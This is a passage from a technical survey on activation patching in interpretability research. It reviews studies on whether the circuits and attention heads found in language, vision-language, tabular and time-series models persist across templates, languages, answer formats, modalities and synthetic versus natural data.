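One possible remedy is to train models that have less room for separate circuits. Sparse models, in which training forces most of the weights to zero, have smaller circuits than ordinary models. If this is because they merge the circuits for different templates, those circuits should also overlap more.

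In small models trained on computer code, circuits found with different templates overlapped only partly. When the task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the mean Jaccard index between templates (where 1 means identical circuits) was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in overall performance. On a task about the Python keywords "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both. Sparse models with fewer nonzero weights showed more overlap between templates. But on the quotation-mark task, overlap with circuits for other tasks rose by a similar amount, so the same few parts may simply have been used for more tasks.

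Even these circuits overlapped considerably. Each contained about 5 percent of the model's edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03.

Whether a complete circuit can be found depends on the number of different circuits, not the number of templates. In GPT-2 small, 15 agreement patterns fell into only two groups. Two circuits might cover the task if new templates kept falling into these groups, but no finite list would if new groups kept appearing. The study does not measure how the number of groups grows as templates are added.

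It does suggest redefining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, but anyone with a new prompt would still have to find out which task the prompt belongs to.

### The same heads with different signals

A head can stay in a circuit while the information it receives changes. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied this without patching in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method uses a single run of the model to trace why a head attended to a particular word.

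A head computes its attention to a word by comparing the vectors at two positions. The method splits each vector into the contributions of earlier components, then splits each contribution along the directions that the head's weights compare. It removes the most influential pieces, called signals, one at a time until the head no longer attends to the word. Repeating the procedure for the components that produced these signals, back through the layers, gives a circuit for a single prompt. Unlike an ordinary edge, an edge in this circuit specifies a direction as well as the two components it connects.

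On the indirect-object task, these circuits formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended heavily on the order of the names at the start of the sentence ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). In Pythia-160M, smaller changes in wording mattered more. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as distinct mechanisms for finding the indirect object.

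Changing the language had a similar effect. The model reused components across four languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. The differences between circuits were consistent with how closely the languages are related. Comparing only the attention heads would have missed much of this variation.

The signals explain where heads attend, but this alone does not explain the model's answer. Removing sets of signals often, but not always, changed performance on the indirect-object task. The meaning of many signals is also unclear. Automatically generated descriptions passed a statistical test for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The claim that the clusters use distinct mechanisms therefore rests on an incomplete understanding of the signals.

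### Indirect-object prompts with repeated names

Other work on the same task found that the heads persist. Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when a prompt repeats both names. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined what the circuit does with such prompts.

The DoubleIO prompts repeat the right answer in a short remark, "Mary was happy", just before John hands over the drink. The TripleIO prompts add a second remark, "Mary sat on a bench", so the right answer appears three times. The table shows the average logit difference for the full model and the original circuit, on 200 prompts of each type. Faithfulness here is the circuit's average divided by the model's.

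| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On the new prompts, the circuit performs much better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which replaces the signals on all paths outside the circuit with an average. In the original circuit, the duplicate token heads receive input only from the second "John", because no other word's path to them mattered on the original sentences. On a DoubleIO prompt, the second "Mary" is also a repeated name and can reach these heads in the full model. The test cuts that path, so the heads mark only "John" as repeated and the name movers output "Mary". One S-inhibition head, 8.6, divides its attention between the two repeated names in the full model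 but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

The new circuits found on the new prompts contained every component of the original circuit. The only additions were edges from the extra words, and edge overlap with the original was 92 percent for DoubleIO and 85 percent for TripleIO. Although the heads stayed the same, the original circuit was an inaccurate description of the model because it lacked a few edges. Checking only whether the circuit still gave the right answer would have missed the problem, because the circuit did so more reliably than the model.

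One or two added sentences also reveal little about whether the same heads would persist in another language or in a multiple-choice question.

### An agreement circuit that transfers

Finding a circuit on one template and then testing it on others gives more direct evidence of what a model relies on than comparing lists of components. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) does this for subject–verb agreement in pythia-1b, which has 16 layers with eight heads each. The paper builds the circuit on prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", using gradient estimates to find candidates and then pruning by hand. The circuit has 18 MLP neurons and one attention head, 13.7. Ten of the neurons detect a plural subject, the head carries that information to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons, located there, raise or lower the probability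 of the matching verb forms.

The model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in log-probability, averaged 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced it to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78 percent. Patching in the circuit's activations from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject, plural instead of singular or the reverse, moved the preference to −2.29. Changing the whole sentence would have moved it to −3.48, so the circuit's sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83 percent.

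| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| With a subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| With an object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| With nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from WikiText | 73% | 82% |

The circuit worked almost as well on most of the new sentences as on the original ones, and it worked better with a subject relative clause. It also continued to work with new nouns and verbs. The two exceptions both involved the words just before the verb. In one, Yao and colleagues added an adverb after the last noun, and sufficiency dropped to 42 percent. They suggest that the eight neurons at the end of the prompt may be specific to predictions that directly follow a noun phrase.

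Moving activations between templates produced the other exception. Activations from short sentences, in which the subject directly precedes the verb, shifted the preference in longer sentences by only 53 to 59 percent of the possible amount, compared with 72 to 97 percent for the other combinations of templates. The subject's position may also explain the split between agreement templates in GPT-2 small.

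Even when the circuit transfers to another template, a fresh search on that template might not return the same 19 parts, because the circuit accounts for only part of the agreement signal. A second head, 15.2, and neurons at the preposition also carry some of it, and the new template could rely on them more.

The heads also changed during training, even with the data held fixed. Pythia-1b relied mainly on heads 15.7 and 15.2 early in training and on head 13.7 later, while its accuracy stayed high. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of a smaller model, pythia-410m, and in every run the three leading heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. Anyone who trains a model further therefore needs to repeat the analysis, even for the same sentences.

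### Antonyms in English, French and multiple choice

Changing the language and the answer format alters a prompt more than changing the template does. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) gave Llama 3.1 models a few examples of a relation to continue, as in "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". Their corrupted prompts broke the relation with pairs such as "house → cold". They patched each attention head's average activation from the clean prompts into the corrupted ones and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

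When attention heads were ranked on English antonyms, and again on a pooled set of English, French and multiple-choice antonyms, the two top-100 lists shared 89 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.80. Two random lists of 100 would share between 2 and 10 heads, depending on the size of the model.

The 89 percent overlap overstates how well the heads persist, because the pooled set includes the English prompts. If the three formats used entirely different sets of 100 heads with equally strong effects, pooling would cut each head's average effect to a third, and the top 100 would be the strongest third of each set. About 33 of them would be on the English list, even though the formats shared no heads. If every English effect were also larger than every effect in the other formats, the pooled list would match the English one completely, still with no shared heads. The observed overlap is well above 33,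 so the formats probably do share heads, but we can't tell from it how many.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) provides better evidence from a follow-up on four models and seven concepts. The follow-up patched activations from prompts in one format into prompts in another, for example from open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones. The same heads ranked highest. A head can score well on this test only if its activation from one format helps in the other, so the result does not depend on pooling.

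These heads nevertheless carried different information in different prompt formats. The sum of their outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

Antonym vectors from different kinds of prompts changed the output of the 70-billion-parameter Llama in different ways. Opiełka and colleagues gave the model a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Adding the vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts mainly raised the probability of fragments that begin French words. The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format begin with a bracket.

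Other heads represented the concept in a way that depended less on format. Opiełka and colleagues found them by checking which heads had similar outputs for the same concept in different formats. A vector built from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format the vector came from. Patching largely missed these heads, since in each of the four models, at most four of the top 20 by this measure were also in the top 20 by patching effect. Patching identified consistent heads across formats, but the information those heads carried changed with the format.

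### Direct answers and written reasoning

Changing how a model answers can make attention heads unnecessary even when the question stays the same. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed each model two sample images with a made-up name and asked which of two further images should have the same name. One repeated the samples' pattern, such as small–large–small, with new shapes, while the other reused objects from the samples in a different pattern.

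Google's Gemma-4-26B almost always chose the image with the same pattern. Patching showed that a few attention heads, above all head 28.12, were responsible for most of this preference. When Minegishi and colleagues set the three strongest heads to zero, the model's direct answers fell to chance. But when they let the altered model reason step by step in writing before answering, it chose the matching pattern 100 percent of the time.

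They conclude that the model uses a different mechanism when it reasons in writing. This is plausible, because a model that has described the pattern in words can read it from its own text. But the experiment shows only that the three heads are not necessary when the model reasons in writing. The undamaged model may still use them, since other heads could take over when these three are missing, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

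It is also uncertain what information the heads carry. The two prompts in the patching experiment differed in whether image A or image B was the match, so a head that only passed on the chosen letter would score as highly as one that represented the pattern. The first kind of head would be necessary for a direct answer, but not once the written reasoning had named the image.

One result counts against this reading. In two Gemma models, removing the three strongest heads also lowered performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles, more than removing three random heads. So the heads matter beyond the original images, although removing heads with a general role in producing answers could have the same effect. Either way, someone who monitored only these three heads could predict that the model would fail at direct answers without them, but would wrongly expect it to fail with written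 reasoning too.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different units. A circuit of 712 edges in GPT-2 small has about five edges for every head in the model, so near-zero edge overlap between agreement templates is compatible with high head overlap. Nainani and colleagues measured both on the indirect-object task and found that the heads overlapped completely and the edges overlapped less. Franco and colleagues traced signals, which are a finer unit still, and found that they varied even where the components stayed the same.

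Averaging over templates also makes lists of heads look more stable. In an invented example, head A has an effect of 0.40 on one template and none on another, head B has the reverse, and head C has an effect of 0.25 on both. A ranks first on the first template and B on the second, but C has the highest average, at 0.25 compared with 0.20 for A and B. With a cut-off of 0.22, a study that averages would correctly report C alone, while a study that scores each template separately would correctly report that the leading head changes.

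The studies also measured different things. A new search finds the parts that score highest on the new data, so it can replace one part with another that does nearly the same job. A transfer test shows whether the old parts still work, and it can succeed even if other parts have become more important. For example, the two senators-and-teachers circuits had few edges in common, yet one of them worked fairly well on the other's prompt. Neither kind of result alone shows whether low overlap means that the model computes the answer differently.

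Researchers cannot tell from the prompts alone which rewording will make an explanation fail, and the number of altered words is a poor guide. Adding an adverb halved the sufficiency of the agreement circuit in pythia-1b, while a longer phrase between subject and verb raised it from 83 to 88 percent. Switching the antonym task to multiple choice changed the whole prompt and the form of the answer, yet patching still picked out the same heads.

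## What changes between text, images and tables, and between synthetic and natural data

A vision-language model can count bananas in a photograph or in a written list. An image encoder turns the photograph into a series of vectors, which occupy positions in the input as words do. The same layers and attention heads then process both. The model could use the same heads to count in either kind of input, and activation patching can test whether it does.

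Researchers can corrupt a sentence by swapping one name for another, but they often corrupt images and numeric table columns with noise or shifted values. A difference in patching results between text and images may therefore come from the corruption method rather than the type of data.

### Matched tasks in words and pictures

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They built five tasks, each with a text version and an image version: counting objects, arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. They corrupted each prompt by replacing it with another from the same task and format that had a different answer, rather than by adding noise.

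Their unit is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. A head that matters at two positions therefore counts as two components. They estimated patching effects from gradients, ranked the components, and took a growing share from the top until the circuit was more than 80 percent faithful on prompts held back from the search. They defined faithfulness as

F = (circuit's score − score with everything corrupted) / (full model's score − score with everything corrupted)

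The score is the logit difference between the right answer and the corrupted prompt's answer. For example, if the full model scored 4 and the fully corrupted model scored −4, a circuit would have to score above 2.4 to pass. The smallest circuits that passed contained 1 to 20 percent of the components. The image circuit contained a larger share of the components than the text circuit in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and an equal share in the other.

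Nikankin and colleagues then divided each circuit into three parts by position. The data positions hold the list or the image, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last one, where the model produces its answer. They compared the text and image circuits part by part and also swapped parts between them.

| Positions | Average overlap between text and image | Faithfulness after exchanging this part |
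|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | Falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Stays high |
| Generation | 38% | Stays high |

The overlap is a Jaccard index rescaled so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0 and identical circuits score 100 percent. Nikankin and colleagues calculated it separately for attention heads and neurons and then averaged the two, so it is hard to draw conclusions about heads alone. For example, the 12 percent overlap at the query positions could come from 24 percent for heads and 0 for neurons, or the reverse.

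The difference in circuit size also limits the overlap. In Qwen2-VL, the text circuit for recalling facts contained 2 percent of the components and the image circuit 8 percent. If their sizes differed by the same ratio at the query positions, their raw Jaccard index there could be at most 0.25, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

The comparison also lacks a baseline from repeated searches. Nikankin and colleagues compared their circuits with random ones but did not report how much two text circuits from separate samples overlap. Żukowska and colleagues found indices of 0.6 to 0.8 when they repeated their search for a single class of image. A similar index for the two text circuits would mean that most of the difference at the query positions comes from the modality, while an index of 0.2 would mean that sampling could account for much of it.

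### Exchanging parts between circuits

The exchange test depends less on such a baseline because it measures performance. To test the query part, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the query components in the circuit for text prompts with those from the image circuit, then ran it on text prompts. They did the same in the other direction and averaged the results. On their scale, 0 is the faithfulness with an equal number of random components in the exchanged part, and 1 is the faithfulness of the original circuit.

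The query and generation parts of the circuits were largely interchangeable between text and images. A researcher who had studied only text could have used those parts for images, although a new search on images would have found mostly different components. Nikankin and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that different components do similar work. Their scaled score is informative only where random components do clearly worse than the originals, because otherwise small differences in faithfulness produce large differences in the score.

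The data part did not transfer between text and images in any of the tasks. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that its components do completely different things for the two kinds of input. The test shows that the components for processing a list cannot process a picture, but the two sets could still extract the same facts from differently encoded inputs.

A further experiment supports this milder reading. Nikankin and colleagues found that a model's vectors for an image gradually become more like its vectors for the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after the information has moved on to the question and the answer. They ran the model on an image, stored its vectors from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. Accuracy on image prompts rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between images and text. They chose the best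 pair of layers for each model and task, which may overstate the gain. But the same procedure usually helped less on text prompts, so the extra processing alone probably does not explain the improvement.

The corruption is unlikely to explain why the exchange failed. Replacing a photograph changes the background and lighting as well as the answer, whereas replacing a list changes only the words. But the arithmetic images showed only the calculation, in black on white, so corrupting them left the background and lighting unchanged, and the data parts still barely overlapped.

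### A false fact in a picture and in a sentence

Researchers can also keep the image fixed and change only the accompanying text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, collected 3,049 images that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and paired each with a sentence stating the same thing. They then asked the model a question, such as what surrounds the tower, and told it either to consider only the image or to ignore the image.

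For patching, they ran each model once with each instruction. Both runs used the same image and question, so the corruption was a change of words even though the evidence was a picture. They replaced the output of the attention layers at the last position, patching all the heads in a layer together. In each of six models, replacing this output in a band of neighbouring layers was enough to switch the answer between what the image showed and what the model had learned in training. The bands were in the middle and upper layers. Their depth varied with the architecture, and the widest covered 12 layers.

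The original models rarely obeyed both instructions on the same image, so Li and colleagues trained them to do so before patching them. This training could have created the mechanism they found, but a direction learned in one of these layers also worked in the original models. With no instruction in the prompt, setting the activation along this direction raised the share of items on which a model could be switched both ways from 14.7 to 37.7 percent. Using a random direction lowered the share to 5.9 percent.

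Their main comparison between pictures and sentences uses accuracy instead of patching. The original models followed the evidence 73.9 percent of the time when it was a sentence and 45.7 percent when it was a picture. When told to ignore the evidence, they did about equally well with sentences (69.5 percent) and pictures (68.9 percent). This fits the result of the exchange test, because the difference is again in using the data, not in handling the instruction. But accuracy cannot show whether the same layers determine the answer for both.

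The two versions also differ in difficulty. A sentence can state that an animal has five legs, but with a picture the model has to count them. On the counting items, the original models could be switched both ways 60.4 percent of the time with sentences but only 2.8 percent with pictures. Li and colleagues therefore treat the sentences as an upper bound. The counting task of Nikankin and colleagues is a fairer comparison because the model has to count the items in the list as well as in the picture.

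Li and colleagues also checked whether the models had lost the visual information. They trained a separate network on ordinary photographs to redraw an image from a model's final-layer image vectors, then gave it the vectors for animals with the wrong number of legs. The redrawn animals kept the wrong number in 93 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model. The final-layer vectors still held the information, but the models have no later layer that could use it, so the result is compatible with the finding that image vectors become text-like too late to be of much use.

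### Noise in images

Many image studies still use noise. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models about objects that were not in the picture. They added random noise to every image vector, with a standard deviation three times that of the clean vectors, and restored one attention or MLP layer at a time. The noise reduced the models' answers to chance. It removes everything the picture shows, so a layer carrying information about the lighting could score well, along with one carrying information about the missing object. Cutting out one object and filling in the background, as Żukowska and colleagues did, is closer to swapping one name for another.

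Liu and colleagues identified a set of layers that favoured false answers to questions about whether an object was present. Weakening these layers also reduced errors about relations between objects, but not errors about attributes such as colour. An explanation found with one kind of question about images can therefore fail with another.

Another of their findings shows that an effect of the chosen score can look like a change in the model. Some layers raised the score of the right answer on images the model judged correctly, but lowered it on images where the model hallucinated something that was not there. This reversal held in all five models. Some of it follows from the design, because when a model hallucinates, its clean run favours the wrong answer. Restoring an activation that carries the clean run's information should then lower the right answer's score, even if the layer has the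 same function in both cases.

### Retrieval heads in synthetic and real documents

The change from synthetic to natural text raises a different difficulty, because the best-known comparison also changes the model. Developers often use generated text to train models to handle long documents, since labelling real ones is laborious. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) compares versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B trained on real or synthetic data. The tasks were to find an answer in one of many paragraphs (MDQA), connect facts from three documents (MuSiQue), and name the two documents that support a claim (SummHay). The synthetic data ranged from paragraphs written by another language model to lookups among random strings.

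Zhao and colleagues identified heads by where they attend, without patching. For the two question-answering tasks, a head retrieves a token if, as the model writes that token, the head gives its highest attention to the same token within the answer in the document. Its retrieval score is

S = (answer tokens the head retrieves) / (all answer tokens)

A head that retrieves three tokens of a four-token answer scores 0.75 on that example, and its final score is the average over examples. Any head with a final score above zero counts as a retrieval head, which is a low bar because retrieving one token in one example is enough.

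On MuSiQue, the Llama models trained on synthetic data had fewer retrieval heads than the model trained on real data, and most of those heads were the same. The model trained on real data had 129. The model trained on the best synthetic data had 112, of which 76 percent were among the 129, and the model trained on random strings had 74, of which 82 percent were. These figures imply Jaccard indices of about 0.55 and 0.43, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of these sizes among Llama's 1,024 heads. The pattern was weaker for the other two tasks.

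The heads' scores also agreed fairly well. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the scores are proportional and 0 if no head has a nonzero score in both models. Real and synthetic versions of a task had similarities above 0.66, except for the random-string versions of MuSiQue and SummHay. The similarity between MDQA and MuSiQue, both with real data, was 0.84 in Llama, but between MDQA and SummHay it was only 0.44. Moving to a different task could therefore change the heads' scores more than moving from real to synthetic documents.

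Greater agreement in scores generally went with better performance on the real task, and Zhao and colleagues call this relationship surprisingly strong. Performance on MuSiQue and SummHay was also strongly correlated with the share of heads from the real data that a synthetic dataset reproduced, more so for Llama than for Mistral. But each of these tasks had only five or six synthetic datasets. Models with similar agreement also differed widely in performance, so knowing that a model uses the right heads is not enough to predict how well it will do.

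Patching between models showed that the model trained on synthetic data used some of the right heads, but those heads did not carry the right information. Zhao and colleagues took activations from the model trained on real data and inserted them into the synthetic-data model while it worked on the real task. For MDQA with random strings, inserting the activations of 71 heads that both models used raised the F1 score, a measure of answer accuracy, from 0.48 to 0.73. Patching 71 of the heads that only the real-data model used lowered it to 0.43, and patching 71 random heads gave 0.50.

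Zhao and colleagues conclude that patching the shared heads works better than patching either of the other groups. Their results for Llama are more mixed than the MDQA example suggests. Patching the shared heads gave the best score of the three in 11 of 17 comparisons, but in only two of the six on MuSiQue. In one of those six, it reduced the F1 score from 0.29 to 0.19.

These results do not separate the effect of the documents from the effect of training. The scores for real data come from a model trained and run on real documents, while the scores for synthetic data come from a different model run on different documents. Running both models on both kinds of document would separate the two effects. If each model relied on its own set of heads for both kinds, the difference would come from training, and a researcher could still apply an explanation from synthetic prompts to natural ones within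 the same model.

Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit is closer to such a test, because the model stayed the same and the circuit worked about as well on natural sentences as on templates. But the circuit covers a simple grammatical rule and consists almost entirely of neurons.

### Tables of numbers

Some transformers take tables directly as input. TabPFN-2.5 receives a table of examples with known answers and a new row, and predicts the answer for that row without further training. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies the heads that move information between a row's columns. The model has 18 layers with three such heads each.

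Gupta and colleagues used two synthetic datasets. The answer was a × b + c in the first and the square of the sum of 50 columns in the second. They removed each head and measured how much the prediction changed. Head 2 had the largest effect on both datasets. Its peak effect was nearly the same size in each, 0.076 and 0.074 standard deviations, but it occurred in layer 0 for the first dataset and layer 16 for the second. They tentatively attribute this shift to the second task's complexity and note that two datasets are too few to establish it.

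Heads 0.2 and 16.2 are as different as any other two heads, because each layer has its own heads with their own weights, and their numbering within a layer is arbitrary. The similar sizes therefore do not mean that one head moved. The results for the individual heads look more stable. Head 0.2 had an effect of 0.076 on the first dataset and 0.066 on the second, so it mattered on both, and 16.2 became slightly more important on the second.

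These effects come from removing heads, and patching gave different results. On the first dataset, the three head numbers reached similar peaks, in layers 13, 12 and 6. On the second, restoring clean activations in heads 17.1 and 13.2 moved the prediction further from its clean value.

The second dataset also shows how corrupting numerical data can fail. Gupta and colleagues first replaced 25 of the 50 columns with random values. This raised the squared sum for some rows and lowered it for others, so the average difference between the clean and corrupted predictions was close to zero. Dividing by that difference to compute recovery scores made some heads look important, but their peaks changed with the random seed.

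Gupta and colleagues then added 3 to each of ten columns, which gave a clear difference. This raises the sum by 30, while the sum of 50 such columns normally has a standard deviation of about 7. The average true answer would rise from 50 to 950. The only corruption that produced a usable signal therefore took the inputs far outside their normal range, where the model may work differently. Swapping two names in a sentence does not move the input nearly as far from normal text.

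### Series of measurements

Time-series models, which forecast quantities such as electricity use, allow a comparison across natural datasets. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) patched one such model, PatchTST, on eight datasets. They cut each input into chunks of 16 time steps, shuffled the chunks, and then restored the clean output of either attention or the MLP in the first layer. They measured how much of the added forecasting error each restoration removed, and the amount for attention varied widely across the datasets.

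| Dataset | Error added by shuffling | Error removed by restoring attention | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 1.129 | 0.229 | 20% |
| ETTm2 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 22% |
| ETTh1 | 0.637 | 0.007 | 1% |
| ETTh2 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Weather | 0.112 | 0.036 | 32% |
| Electricity | 0.691 | 0.058 | 8% |
| Exchange | 0.183 | 0.005 | 3% |
| Traffic | 1.071 | 0.108 | 10% |

The ranking depends on the scale. In absolute terms, patching attention removed ten times as much error on ETTm1 as on ETTm2, but the shares of error removed are nearly equal because shuffling did far less damage on ETTm2. The severity of the same corruption can vary between series. Kim and Kim also trained a separate model for each dataset, so the differences may reflect training as much as the data, as with the retrieval heads. They patched whole layers, so individual heads could vary more or less.

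Restoring the MLP removed more error than restoring attention on seven of the eight datasets, but Kim and Kim warn against concluding that the MLP matters more. The MLP receives the attention layer's output, so its stored clean activation already includes some of attention's contribution.

They also changed the corruption while keeping the model and dataset fixed, which tests the confound directly. In another model, iTransformer, they either shuffled the chunks or shifted each variable in time by a different random amount. On the Electricity data, restoring attention removed 0.045 of the error after shuffling but only 0.011 after shifting. On ETTh1, it removed 0.073 and 0.039. If one study had shuffled text-like inputs and another had shifted numerical ones, readers could easily have mistaken a difference of this size for a difference between kinds of data.

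### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison between a list and a picture would use one model with unchanged weights, and the same question, facts and answer words. The corruption would change one fact, the same one in both, for example by turning one banana into a fork. Image-editing models make such edits to pictures increasingly practical. The researcher would test only items that the model answers correctly in both versions. Otherwise, the researcher would be comparing a circuit for a task the model can do with one for a task it often fails. In the study by Nikankin and colleagues, for example, Gemma-3 named the right colour 76 percent of the time from text but 46 percent from images.

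The patching direction, the score and the unit would also have to match, and each modality would need at least two samples as a baseline. Image circuits tend to be larger, so it would help to compare circuits both at equal faithfulness and at equal size.

Changing only the question, from "How many bananas?" to "How many forks?", cannot test the part of the circuit that differed most, although it would be easier and would make the corruption identical in both versions. In these models, a position receives information only from earlier positions, except that in some of them, positions within the same image can exchange information. If the list or picture comes before the question, its activations are the same in the original and corrupted runs, so patching them changes nothing. Li and colleagues' method has the same limit, so it can show where a model selects between the picture and what it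 learned in training, but not how it processes the picture.

No study discussed here meets all of these conditions. Nikankin and colleagues come closest for text and images, but they do not report a separate overlap for attention heads or a repeated-sample baseline. None of the studies patched heads in a single model on both synthetic and natural documents. The evidence on tables is weaker still, because Gupta and colleagues compared one synthetic table with another. No study gave one model the same facts in both a table and prose, so it is unknown whether heads found with sentences would matter for a table.

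## Whether different heads mean a different mechanism

Researchers often use circuits as stand-ins for mechanisms. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), for example, proposes comparing the circuits for two tasks to measure how similar their mechanisms are. But patching could identify different heads for English and French sentences for other reasons, so different heads alone don't show that the model computes the answer differently.

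Suppose patching on one set of sentences identifies head A as the head that copies the right name to the output, and patching on another set identifies head B. The model may have two mechanisms, discarding the repeated name in one set and picking the first name in the other. Or it may use the same mechanism in both sets, discarding the repeated name each time, but with A doing the copying in one set and B in the other. Or both heads may copy the name in both sets, and patching finds only one of them each time because one is enough or because both are close to the cut-off.

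Each case would cause a different problem for someone relying on the explanation. If there are two mechanisms, the description "the model discards the repeated name" would be false for the other set of sentences. If A and B take turns copying the name, the description is still true, but a monitor that watches only A would miss the copying whenever B does it. If both heads always copy the name, a monitor on A would still work, but the list of heads was incomplete from the start.

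### The transfer test

A transfer test takes a circuit found on one kind of data and runs it on another, which can help tell these cases apart. In the invented example below, the two circuits in each pair have 150 edges each and share 50 of them. Each pair therefore has 250 distinct edges, so the Jaccard index is 50/250, or 0.20.

| Pair of circuits | Overlap | Accuracy at home | Accuracy on the other circuit's data |
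|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| R and S | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

P and Q are nearly interchangeable. Two-thirds of their edges differ, but P's edges work almost as well on Q's data as Q's own edges do. Only R and S appear to use different mechanisms, and edge overlap alone would not have distinguished the two pairs.

Even the score of 0.40 needs to be compared with the full model's score. If the full model scored 0.95 on one kind of data and 0.45 on the other, R's 0.40 on the second would nearly match it. A circuit can also fail on new data because it lacks a few connections needed only for those data, while the rest of the mechanism is unchanged.

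A high score does not establish whether the full model relies on P's edges when it processes Q's data. Removing P from the full model and running the remaining model on Q's data would help settle this. If the model kept its accuracy, it would have another way to compute the answer.

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran large-scale transfer tests in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a task with a single rule. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. To corrupt the prompt, they replaced the repeated five words with other random words.

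The rule is the same whichever words the prompt contains, so Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were in Pythia's training data. They made four frequency bands of 703 lowercase words each, matched for length, and a control condition that drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. They found the circuits with ACDC, a method that patches edges one at a time and discards those that barely affect the output. They used three fresh datasets for each of the five conditions and got 75 circuits across the five models.

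| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.366, but circuits for the same band overlapped by only 0.385. Most of what could be mistaken for specialisation is therefore variation that appears whenever the search is repeated on fresh data. The remaining gap is small but statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency does influence which edges the search keeps.

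The circuits worked almost as well in other conditions, losing 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy on average. Circuits from different datasets for the same band were also interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits, yet across the five models a circuit kept 99 to 102 percent of its accuracy on another dataset from its band.

The averages don't show one large asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92.1 percent on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7 percent on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. A search on easy inputs can discard edges that only harder inputs need, even when the mechanism is the same. This explanation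 is plausible, but a reader who saw only the 71.7 percent might have concluded that the mechanisms differ.

### The edges and heads that the circuits share

The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to perform the task well, recovering 71 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14 percent in the largest. Adding edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore share a working core, but its exact edges vary. Even the edges found in most conditions differed somewhat from band to band, with an average overlap of 0.66 in Pythia-1.4b.

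The heads varied less across conditions than the edges did. Previous token heads and induction heads are part of the standard account of copying in transformers, and they also appear in the indirect-object circuit. Most of these heads were in the core shared by all conditions, including every head in Pythia-1b that Bayat Makou and colleagues labelled an induction head. The edges that varied came disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. A researcher comparing only the main copying heads would have seen far less variation.

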